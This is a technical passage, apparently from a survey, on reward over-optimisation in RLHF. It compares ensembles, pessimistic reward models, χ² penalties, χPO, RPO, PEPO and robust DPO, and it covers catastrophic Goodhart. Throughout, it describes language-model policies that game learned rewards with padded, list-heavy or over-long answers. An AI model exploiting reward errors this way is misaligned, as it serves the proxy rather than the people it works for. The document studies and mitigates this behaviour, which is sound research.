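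Uncertainty doesn't by itself require a lower reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertain reward. At β = 1 this gives B an effective reward of 8.2. A search for high scores tends to find overrated responses, which is the argument for the pessimistic sign, as it is for lower confidence bounds.

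### What ensembles achieved

The experiments that established ensembles in this field date from 2023 and used models tiny by current standards. Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

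The best-of-N experiments used 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and values of N up to 12,500. All three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean over-optimised when labels were flipped.

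PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 for the same effect and lost a good deal of gold score. With flipped labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. As the theory would suggest, the variance penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the models disagreed. Four or five models worked about equally well, and three did noticeably worse.

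The random flips may have made the method look more effective than it is. They add noise but don't cause every model to learn the same wrong preference, as real annotators might if they tended to favour long answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. The third task was writing news summaries consistent with the source article. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

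These reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, but they also tended to overrate the responses that the others ranked highest. This suggests that the five models in Coste's ensembles, which all started from the same pretrained model, understated the uncertainty.

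On Reddit summaries, best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs, both using the mean reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules for combining the rewards, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum worse overall. More cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller models on Reddit summaries. Together with Coste's results, this suggests that caution matters most when reward models are small or labels are noisy, and that the ensemble's diversity matters more than the choice of rule. In reinforcement learning, policies over-optimised against even the diverse ensembles in some cases, and a separate language model that was not trained on the preference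 data detected more of this over-optimisation than the larger reward model did.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for undesirable patterns that the ensemble had not prevented, and found five. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue replies were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post. Policies trained to write factually accurate news summaries wrote shorter ones and dropped numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong. The individual reward models rewarded the same patterns, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

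A little algebra shows why agreement is such weak evidence. Suppose each model's error has variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the average of k models then has variance

v (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k),

while the variance that a developer observes between the models' scores is, on average, only v(1 − ρ). With five models and ρ = 0.8, averaging cuts the error variance by just 16%, and the observed variance is a fifth of the true error variance. As ρ approaches 1, the models agree perfectly and are exactly as wrong as any one of them. None of the combination rules can help in that case, because each gives the common score back unchanged.

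*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the policy. As the ensemble gains unbiased reward models, their errors cancel and the policy approaches the one the gold reward would have produced. If the models share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one that is best under the biased reward.

The correlation is also likely to rise during training. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimated it for examples far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. Strong optimisation pressure moves a policy towards such examples. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to have the same weakness, since it doesn't measure how far a response is from the training data.

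### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

One alternative skips the uncertainty estimate and teaches a single reward model to be suspicious of whatever the policy finds. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

(average reward of the best-of-n responses − average reward of the reference policy's responses) + w × (loss on the human comparisons).

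Each step selects, for each prompt, the response that the current reward model scores highest among 64 samples. The update then lowers the scores of these responses relative to the reference responses. The last term, the loss on the human comparisons, limits this reduction, since a reward model that scored good answers too low would no longer predict the human choices. High scores therefore fall only where the comparisons provide no evidence for them. In principle, this can correct some errors that a whole ensemble would share, such as rewarding lists when the annotators never expressed a preference for them. It cannot correct a mistake that the annotators made consistently, because doing so would increase the loss on the comparisons.

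They tested the method on Reddit summaries with models of 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often the policy's summary beat a human one:

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate without KL penalty | Win rate with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 40.8% | 36.0% |
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 40.2% |

Without a KL penalty, PPO collapsed on the ordinary reward but not on the pessimistic one, even though the pessimistic policy ended 114 nats from the reference. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. It is much weaker evidence of an improvement on standard practice, since the ordinary reward with a KL penalty came within 0.6 points of the pessimistic reward. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward made the results worse, which suggests that combining the two can make training too cautious. The method did better on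 a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known. It scored 98.3, against 95.0 for DPO, the next best method.

### Making uncertain responses count for less

Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward as it is and make the KL penalty depend on the uncertainty. The policy pays βσ² log(π/π_ref) for each response instead of β log(π/π_ref), where σ² is the variance among the ensemble's scores. Setting the derivative to zero gives

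π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r − ν)/(βσ²) − 1 ),

where ν is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Their own statement of the solution omits ν, but it can't be dropped when σ² varies between responses, since adding 10 to every reward would then change the policy.) As σ² grows, the probability of a response tends towards 1/e of its reference value, or about 37%, however high or low its score is. This is milder than subtracting λσ² from the reward, which would drive the probability towards zero.

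In the 2024 experiments, Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 small GPT-2 policies with the weighted penalty and 40 with ordinary PPO, then scored them with a larger reward model. The average score was 0.22 with the penalty and 0.34 with ordinary PPO, compared with 0.19 for the reference policy. The penalty reduced the variance in outcomes from 0.06 to 0.012, but it also reduced the average gain over the reference policy by four fifths.

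A year later, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* repeated the comparison with 80 policies of each type and found no such loss. The cautious policies averaged 0.34 and the ordinary ones 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5% of the cautious policies ended below the reference policy, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The paper also reports that risk fell by 5 to 29 percentage points for two newer policies, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. In those tests, though, a language model gave each response a range of scores, training used a random score from that range, and the midpoint was treated as the true score. This design made the errors unbiased, as the paper's theory also assumes, and ruled out a shared error.

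*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) applies a similar idea to the group-based advantages of GRPO. In the paper's example, a request for a brief, practical tip gets four responses. A good short answer scores 8. A padded answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group mean to 9. The padded answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so training discourages the good answer.

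Their method, UARM, uses quantile regression to split each response's possible rewards into bins of equal probability. A calibration step known as conformal prediction then decides how many bins to use. For each response in a held-out set with known ratings, it finds the smallest number of neighbouring bins that contains the true rating, always taking the narrowest run of that length. It then picks the number that is enough for 90% of the held-out responses. For a new response, the width of that many bins measures the uncertainty, and UARM converts it into a noise variance n². With s² for the variance of the group's rewards after subtracting the average noise, the new advantage is

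[s² / (s² + n²)] × (r − group mean)/s.

The first factor is close to 1 for a response with a narrow range and close to 0 for one with a wide range, so a padded answer with a very wide range would have almost no influence. But the group mean in the formula is still the plain average, 9, so the good answer, at 8, gets a negative advantage. The formula also shrinks both negative and positive advantages. UARM therefore does more to reduce the influence of uncertain responses than to discourage them, which makes it less pessimistic than the methods above.

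Pan and colleagues report only tests of reward prediction and leave policy training largely to future work, although they promise less reward hacking in their abstract. They ranked test responses by uncertainty and measured how well the reward model predicted ratings for the more certain half. On three datasets it explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance in ratings, a small gain over the 53%, 77% and 96% for the best of the other methods. *Range-GRPO* (2026) has since trained policies with UARM on mathematics problems, as a baseline for its own method.

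### Checking calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are as large and as frequent as it implies. With numerical ratings, a developer can count how often the true rating falls inside the model's 90% range. With 500 fresh ratings, the count is accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points. The overall figure can hide poor calibration on some prompts. If the ranges contain the true rating 95% of the time on easy prompts and 70% of the time on hard ones, and a fifth of prompts are hard, the total is still 90%. A safer check is to sort the responses by predicted variance, divide them into groups and compare the average squared error in each group with the predicted variance. If the squared error averages four times the predicted variance in every group, multiplying the variance by four corrects the estimate. If the ratio differs between groups, the estimate is misranking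 responses and no single factor will correct it.

With comparisons instead of ratings, the developer can collect the pairs in which the model gives one response about a 70% chance of winning and check whether people chose that response about 70% of the time. The Brier score, the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², summarizes this in one number. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on it because the usual procedure records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win. The important change is to keep the annotators' confidence in the labels, and the usual logarithmic loss can use such labels too.

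The choice of test responses matters at least as much as the choice of score. Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only if new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and policy training changes that distribution. Pan and colleagues, who took their calibration set from the training data, list this as a limitation. A developer should therefore collect new ratings for the policy's own responses at several points during training. The most informative responses to rate have a high effective reward and little disagreement among the models. The policy is moving towards these responses, and if they are bad, the penalty has not lowered their reward enough.

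## Choosing the penalty for leaving the reference model

The methods above lower each response's reward according to an estimate of how wrong that reward might be. A penalty for leaving the reference policy needs no such estimate, because it depends only on the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to each response. It can still protect against reward error if the reward model learned from the reference policy's responses, because there is then little evidence about responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The protection depends on how fast the penalty rises as responses become rarer under the reference policy, and the ordinary KL penalty rises slowly.

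### The KL penalty as a worst case

The standard objective already contains a form of pessimism. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a policy trained with a KL penalty is the best reply to an imagined adversary who changes the rewards. Fix a prompt, and let Δ(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y. For every policy π,

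β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] },

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The proof uses the same tilting step as the derivation of the effective reward. With π_Δ ∝ π_ref exp(Δ/β), any Δ satisfies

E_π[Δ] − β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] = β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β KL(π ‖ π_Δ).

The last term vanishes when π_Δ equals π and makes the right-hand side smaller otherwise. The maximum is therefore β KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the adversary reaches it with

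Δ(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Subtracting the identity from the average reward turns the standard objective into a worst case:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] }.

The adversary lowers the rewards by Δ, and the second term penalises it for doing so. Brekelmans and colleagues also state the result with a hard limit, which lets the adversary choose any Δ with E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1. If the true reward is r − Δ for some Δ within this limit, the policy's true average reward is at least as high as the penalised objective. A larger β allows larger values of Δ, so it protects against larger errors in the reward.

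The worst Δ lowers the reward of responses that training has made more likely and raises the reward of the others. In the two-response example from the start of the report, training at β = 0.25 raises response B's probability from 10% to 86%. The adversary then lowers B's reward from 1 to 0.46 and raises A's from 0 to 0.46, so the policy gains nothing by changing its probabilities. But B's true quality was −1, so the proxy had overestimated it by 2, and the adversary subtracted only 0.54.

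### Where the KL protection runs out

Suppose every response has a true quality of 0, and the proxy is right about all of them except one, which it overestimates by d. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, the fee is

β log(1 − p + p e^(d/β)).

This is also the amount by which the trained policy's penalised objective overstates its true average reward. For β = 0.1 and p = one in a million:

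| Overestimate d | Response's probability after training | Objective minus true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 0.002 |
| 1.38 | 50% | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 99.8% | 0.62 |
| 3.0 | almost 100% | 1.62 |

The turning point is β log(1/p), about 1.4 here. Below it, the penalty keeps nearly all of the error out of the gap. Above it, the policy gives the overrated response most of the time, and each further unit of overestimation adds almost a full unit to the gap.

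For a response a thousand times rarer, the turning point rises only to 2.1, but the likely error rises much faster. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, the number of records of a response is proportional to p, so the standard error of its estimated quality grows like 1/√p. A response a thousand times rarer therefore has a standard error about 32 times as large, but the KL penalty offsets an error only 1.5 times as large.

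### Coverage and the χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues use a penalty that keeps pace with this uncertainty. It rests on the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref] = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ π_ref (π/π_ref − 1)². (Their own definition of χ² includes a factor of ½, so in their notation C = 1 + 2χ².) The coefficient is 1 when the two policies agree. A high coefficient means poor coverage, because the policy favours responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

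The coefficient limits how far the reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error for response y, and let ε be its root-mean-square value over the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Σ π |e| = Σ (π/√π_ref) · (√π_ref |e|) ≤ √(Σ π²/π_ref) · √(Σ π_ref e²) = √C(π) · ε.

The average error under the new policy is thus at most √C times the error under the reference policy. Because comparisons measure only differences in quality, Huang and colleagues prove the bound for the difference in quality between a response from π and one from π_ref.

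Take a response with a reference probability of 0.0001 and a reward model with ε = 0.05. As the policy gives this response more often, keeping the others in proportion, the two measures diverge:

| Probability under the new policy | KL in nats | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 101 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
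| 100% | 9.2 | 10,000 | 5.0 |

The case in the last row can occur. A reward model that is wrong by 5 on this response and exactly right on all others has a root-mean-square error of √(0.0001 × 25) = 0.05.

A χ² penalty works because it grows faster than the possible error. Write s for √C(π). The reward error is at most sε, and a penalty of ½βχ² equals ½βs² apart from a constant. The difference sε − ½βs² never exceeds ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves. The KL penalty gives no such bound. If a policy always gives the same response, and that response has probability p under the reference model, the possible error is ε/√p and the penalty is β log(1/p), so the difference grows without limit as p shrinks.

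Huang and colleagues build an example in which this matters. With 5,000 comparisons on a single prompt, it has four responses. A safe response has a reference probability of 50% and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.0001 each; one is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worth 0. A common but useless response takes up the rest. In about one dataset in seven, neither rare response appears, so the data give no hint about which of them is the excellent one. Suppose the learned reward has them the wrong way round. The policies that are optimal for this reward then earn the following true averages:

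| β | KL penalty | KL plus ½χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The KL penalty works at β = 0.1 but fails badly at β = 0.05. With the χ² term, the policy stays close to the safe response's 0.5 throughout. Huang and colleagues then add a second prompt on which the best response is only slightly better than the rest, so a large β loses reward there. With both prompts, no β works well for the KL penalty. Its regret shrinks no faster than 1/log n as the number of comparisons n grows, while the χ² version's regret shrinks like 1/√n.

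The χ² penalty is a disadvantage when the learned reward is right. Even if the reward had correctly identified the excellent response, the cautious policy would give that response less than 1% of the time at any of these values of β. Like the margin method, the χ² penalty competes only with well-covered policies.

### Changing one line of DPO

A developer could train on the χ² penalty with PPO, or use it to choose among sampled responses at run time. Huang and colleagues instead build it into DPO and call the result χPO. The derivation follows DPO's. For the penalty β(½χ² + KL), the reward at the optimum is

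r(x, y) = β φ(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt, with φ(z) = z + log z.

Under the KL penalty alone, φ(z) would be log z. So χPO is DPO with one function replaced:

−log σ(β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l)),

where z_w and z_l are the probability ratios π/π_ref of the preferred and rejected responses. The method also clips the difference inside σ, because the ratio z can be enormous for a long text. The KL part has to stay, since a pure χ² penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula can't recover a reward from a probability of zero.

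The extra z means that a smaller change in the policy can represent a strong preference. Suppose one response is better than another by one unit of reward, and the policy leaves the worse one at its reference probability. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss pushes the probability of the better response towards e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times its reference value, as far as the limit of 1 allows, while the χPO loss pushes it towards 8.8 times that value.

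For the guarantee, let π* be any policy the developer would like to match. Up to constant factors, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by

ε √C(π*) + β C(π*) + ε²/β.

The middle term is the regret from too much caution, and the last is the regret from too little. Choosing β in proportion to ε/√C(π*) makes all three terms similar in size, so the regret is of order ε√C(π*). Because ε shrinks like 1/√n, achieving the same regret against a policy with twice the coverage coefficient takes about twice as many comparisons. If the developer doesn't know C(π*) and sets β from ε alone, it takes about four times as many. The bound doesn't depend on the trained policy's own coverage, which is what a pessimistic method should achieve.

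This result assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and that the trained model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the bound shows how regret scales but can't be used to decide how many labels to buy. The Bradley-Terry assumption matters because it rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, no method can succeed merely because the data cover the policy it is meant to match.

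They tested χPO against DPO on Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, in the first row, the difference is well within the noise, so a developer who tunes β and stops early would gain little peak quality from χPO. Its benefit is robustness to bad settings, which is useful when checking the true quality of every run is impractical. At β = 0.05, χPO still lost eight points between two and four passes, so it reduced over-optimisation there but did not remove it.

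### Adding a supervised loss

In the four-response example at β = 0.05, DPO lowers the probability of the safe response from 50% to about 19% and that of the useless response to almost zero. Every response in the dataset becomes less likely, and the lost probability goes to a response that nobody compared. Developers see a similar pattern in real DPO runs, where even the preferred responses become less likely during training. An obvious remedy is to add a term that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred responses likely.

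Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this remedy from an adversary. They start from

max over π, min over r of { η E[r(y) − r(y_b) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + loss(r) },

where y comes from the policy and y_b from a fixed baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The loss is the usual one for fitting a reward to the comparisons. The adversary looks for a reward under which the policy does poorly relative to the baseline, but pays for any reward that fits the comparisons badly. This price takes the place of a confidence set, a fixed list of rewards that the data don't rule out. The weight η sets how strongly the adversary pursues a low value.

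Next, they swap the order, so that the adversary chooses the reward first and the policy replies. The best reply to a reward r is the exact solution of the standard objective, π_r, and its penalised value is β log Z. Writing r(y_b) in terms of π_r, as DPO does, cancels the rescaling constant Z:

β log Z − r(y_b) = −β log π_r(y_b) + β log π_ref(y_b).

The last term doesn't depend on the policy in training. The whole problem becomes

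DPO loss + ηβ × the average of −log π(y_b | x).

The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation, or RPO. They illustrate it with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beat b. DPO can minimise its loss by giving b a probability of zero, and can then split the rest between a and c in any way, though c may be terrible. The supervised term prevents this by pushing a's probability to 1.

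They retrained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters from the Zephyr family, with a small weight on the added term (η = 0.005). On 150 held-out prompts per model, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. The standard error with so few prompts is about four points, so neither result is convincing alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures length-adjusted wins against GPT-4, RPO reached 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for one model and 15.5% against 15.4% for the other. RPO also scored slightly higher for both models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. RPO kept the probability of the preferred responses higher than DPO did, but this is weak evidence of better answers because the added term directly trains for it.

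As with χPO, the guarantee is that regret shrinks like 1/√n when the data cover the policy to be matched. But swapping the order of the adversary and the policy requires a convexity condition. For any two rewards the model can represent, it must also represent a third that does at least as well for the adversary as any weighted average of the two, whatever the policy. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition, and that the guarantee fails without it.

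In their four-response example, suppose the reward model can represent only two functions, one for each way of labelling the rare responses. Neither rare response is in the data, so both functions fit equally well and give the same supervised loss. Training may settle on the wrong one, as DPO did. If the model could also represent the average of the two functions, both rare responses would score 0.5. The adversary would choose that average because it gives the policy less to exploit. At β = 0.05, the policy would then give the safe response more than 99.9% of the time. A large network can probably approximate many such averages, so the failure may be less common in practice than this example suggests, although the proof still doesn't extend to large networks.

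### Preference data from other models

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses, and RPO needs a baseline that the data cover. UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities an outside developer can't obtain. With such data, a response may be rare under the reference policy but common in the data, or the reverse, and the ratio π/π_ref then doesn't measure how far π departs from the distribution of responses in the data.

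*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to avoid the problem. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one low-rank adapter on each with a cautious form of DPO. In the theoretical version, the caution amounts to adding two imaginary defeats to each response's record against another. A response that won 3 of 4 comparisons counts as having won 3 of 6, which cuts its estimated advantage from 1.10 to 0. For a response that won 300 of 400, the estimate falls only from 1.10 to 1.08.

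PEPO combines the trained policies by correcting their probabilities to a common scale, taking the lowest one for each response, and rescaling the results to sum to one. This gives the optimal KL-penalised policy for the minimum of the ensemble's implicit rewards, so PEPO extends to DPO the rule of taking the minimum over reward models. For example, suppose two policies give three responses the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Without the correction, the minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 71%, 14% and 14%.

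Nobody can compute these minima for every possible text, but PEPO can still sample from the combined policy. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability for the response. In the example, it accepts 70% of draws. When the members disagree strongly, it rejects most draws, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could then answer "I do not know". For their larger experiments, they used a faster approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time.

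They trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model, using each method's best epoch:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is clear for both models. In the same table, the two older methods were level on Llama and ten points apart on Mistral. Barla and colleagues found that DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, and that stopping at the lowest validation loss did not pick its best version. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, given enough members.

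The theory doesn't closely match these experiments. It covers only the tabular case, with a finite list of prompts and responses and no generalisation between them, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. It also requires many ensemble members. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses to each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives L = 51, while two or three members were enough in practice. On two of the models, adding more made results worse because each member had less data. PEPO also has to run every member when it generates text, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further. Like other ensembles, it can't correct a flaw that annotators consistently favour.

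### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

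The construction is simple. The policy copies the reference policy almost always, but with probability 10/t it gives a response with a reward above t. This raises the average reward by at least 10, whatever t is. The cost depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

| Threshold t | Share of responses changed | KL if the tail is e^(−t) | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | Coverage coefficient if the tail is 1/t³ |
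|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The gain of 10 always requires about 10 nats of KL divergence with an exponential tail, but almost none with the heavier tail. If the extreme rewards in the heavier tail are errors, the policy scores very well although nearly all of its responses, and so its true quality, are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the adversarial formulation, a heavy-tailed overestimate makes E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] infinite for every β, so no KL coefficient protects against it.

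The coverage coefficient does detect this policy, as the last column shows, because a tail of 1/t³ has a finite variance and the Cauchy-Schwarz bound still applies. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite and the coefficient would also fall back towards 1 as t grows. Capping the reward removes the problem for both penalties because it limits the size of the error. For example, a judge that marks from 1 to 10 can be wrong by at most 9.

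Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β raises true quality without limit if the error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true quality has no upper limit. They add that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's rewards had a light tail, and the result for the larger model was ambiguous. Samples of this size would usually miss a one-in-a-million response, so they also searched directly for token strings with high rewards. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from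 the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is good evidence against extreme rewards that can be reached with little KL divergence in those two models. It is less informative about newer reward models or rewards from other sources, such as automated tests.

### Low test error and high regret

Even a bounded reward with a small average error can lead to a bad policy. In the table of coverage coefficients, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 was wrong by 5 on one response in 10,000, and a policy optimized for high reward could give that response every time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) proves more generally that for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a policy can be optimal for the learned reward and still have high regret, although for a given data distribution, a small enough error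 guarantees low regret. Similar failures remain possible with a KL penalty.

For language models, the average error under the reference policy may have to be impossibly small to guarantee a small error on a single response. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Guaranteeing an error below 1 on that response from the average alone would require a root-mean-square error below about 10⁻¹⁵.

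Ordinary training also takes policies far beyond the range where these bounds are informative. By Jensen's inequality, the coverage coefficient is at least e^KL, so a policy 10 nats from the reference has a coefficient of at least 22,000. The policy that Xu and colleagues trained on their pessimistic reward reached 114 nats, which implies a coefficient above 10⁴⁹, yet it did not collapse. Such policies can work because a reward model trained on some responses is often roughly accurate on similar new ones, and the coverage bounds don't account for this.

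## Optimising against a set of plausible rewards: worst value or worst regret

Barla and colleagues point out that ordinary preference training and DPO both maximise the fitted reward as if it were exact. But a response that annotators compared only once may have won by luck. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that DPO overfits such comparisons, and that staying close to the initial model, as DPO and χPO do, does not add enough pessimism to prevent this overfitting.

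A more direct method is to find the rewards that are plausible given the comparisons and train the policy for the worst of them. "Worst" can mean the reward under which the policy scores lowest (worst value) or the one under which it falls furthest short of the best policy (worst regret). These two criteria can lead to very different policies.

### Confidence sets fitted to comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear. It equals θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features of the response and θ holds their unknown weights. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate θ̂. For each comparison, let z be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let H be the sum of zzᵀ over all comparisons. The confidence set contains every θ with

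(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ², where ρ² is proportional to (d + log(1/p)) / γ².

p is the accepted chance that the set misses the true weights, and γ is the smallest value of σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) over the reward gaps g that the developer allows. γ is small if some responses beat others almost every time, because a comparison with a predictable result carries little information. As with a Bayesian last layer, the set shrinks only in the directions along which the compared responses differ.

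Let v be the policy's average features minus those of a fixed baseline. The lowest average reward in the set is then

vᵀθ̂ − ρ √(vᵀ H⁻¹ v).

Choosing the policy that maximises this is called pessimistic maximum likelihood. Its regret shrinks like 1/√n when the n comparisons cover the best policy's features. Zhu and colleagues also give an example in which the policy that is optimal under θ̂ has constant expected regret, however large n is.

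The square root is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is relative to the spread of the data in each direction. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalises a similar distance in a reward model's learned features, and proves that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that feature space. The paper reports that over-optimised responses were clear outliers in that space across four language models and 15 datasets. But this distance depends on how the reference policy's responses vary, not on which differences annotators judged. If those responses vary in politeness but no comparison tests it, the penalty treats a change in politeness as safe.

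The linear assumption lets comparisons on one prompt inform the reward on another, but it fails badly when the true reward is nonlinear. Suppose the only feature is length, the compared responses have 50 to 200 words, and annotators prefer the longer ones. The fitted weight might be 0.010 per word, with a confidence set from 0.008 to 0.012. Even the lowest weight puts a 2,000-word response about 15 points above a 100-word one, so the pessimistic policy produces the longest responses it can. Annotators might hate 2,000-word responses, but every reward in the set favours longer ones, and more comparisons of short responses would only shrink the set.

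### Robust DPO

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) drops the features and gives every response its own reward. For one prompt, the responses are the points of a graph, with a line between any two that annotators compared, weighted by the number of comparisons. H then becomes the graph's Laplacian matrix. The plausible rewards for a response y lie within κ(y) of its estimated reward, where κ(y) is ρ times the square root of y's diagonal entry in the (generalised) inverse of H.

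Suppose annotators compared A with B 100 times and B with C four times. The margins depend on which reward counts as zero:

| Response | Margin if the average is zero | Margin if A is zero | Margin if C is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18ρ | 0 | 0.51ρ |
| B | 0.17ρ | 0.10ρ | 0.50ρ |
| C | 0.34ρ | 0.51ρ | 0 |

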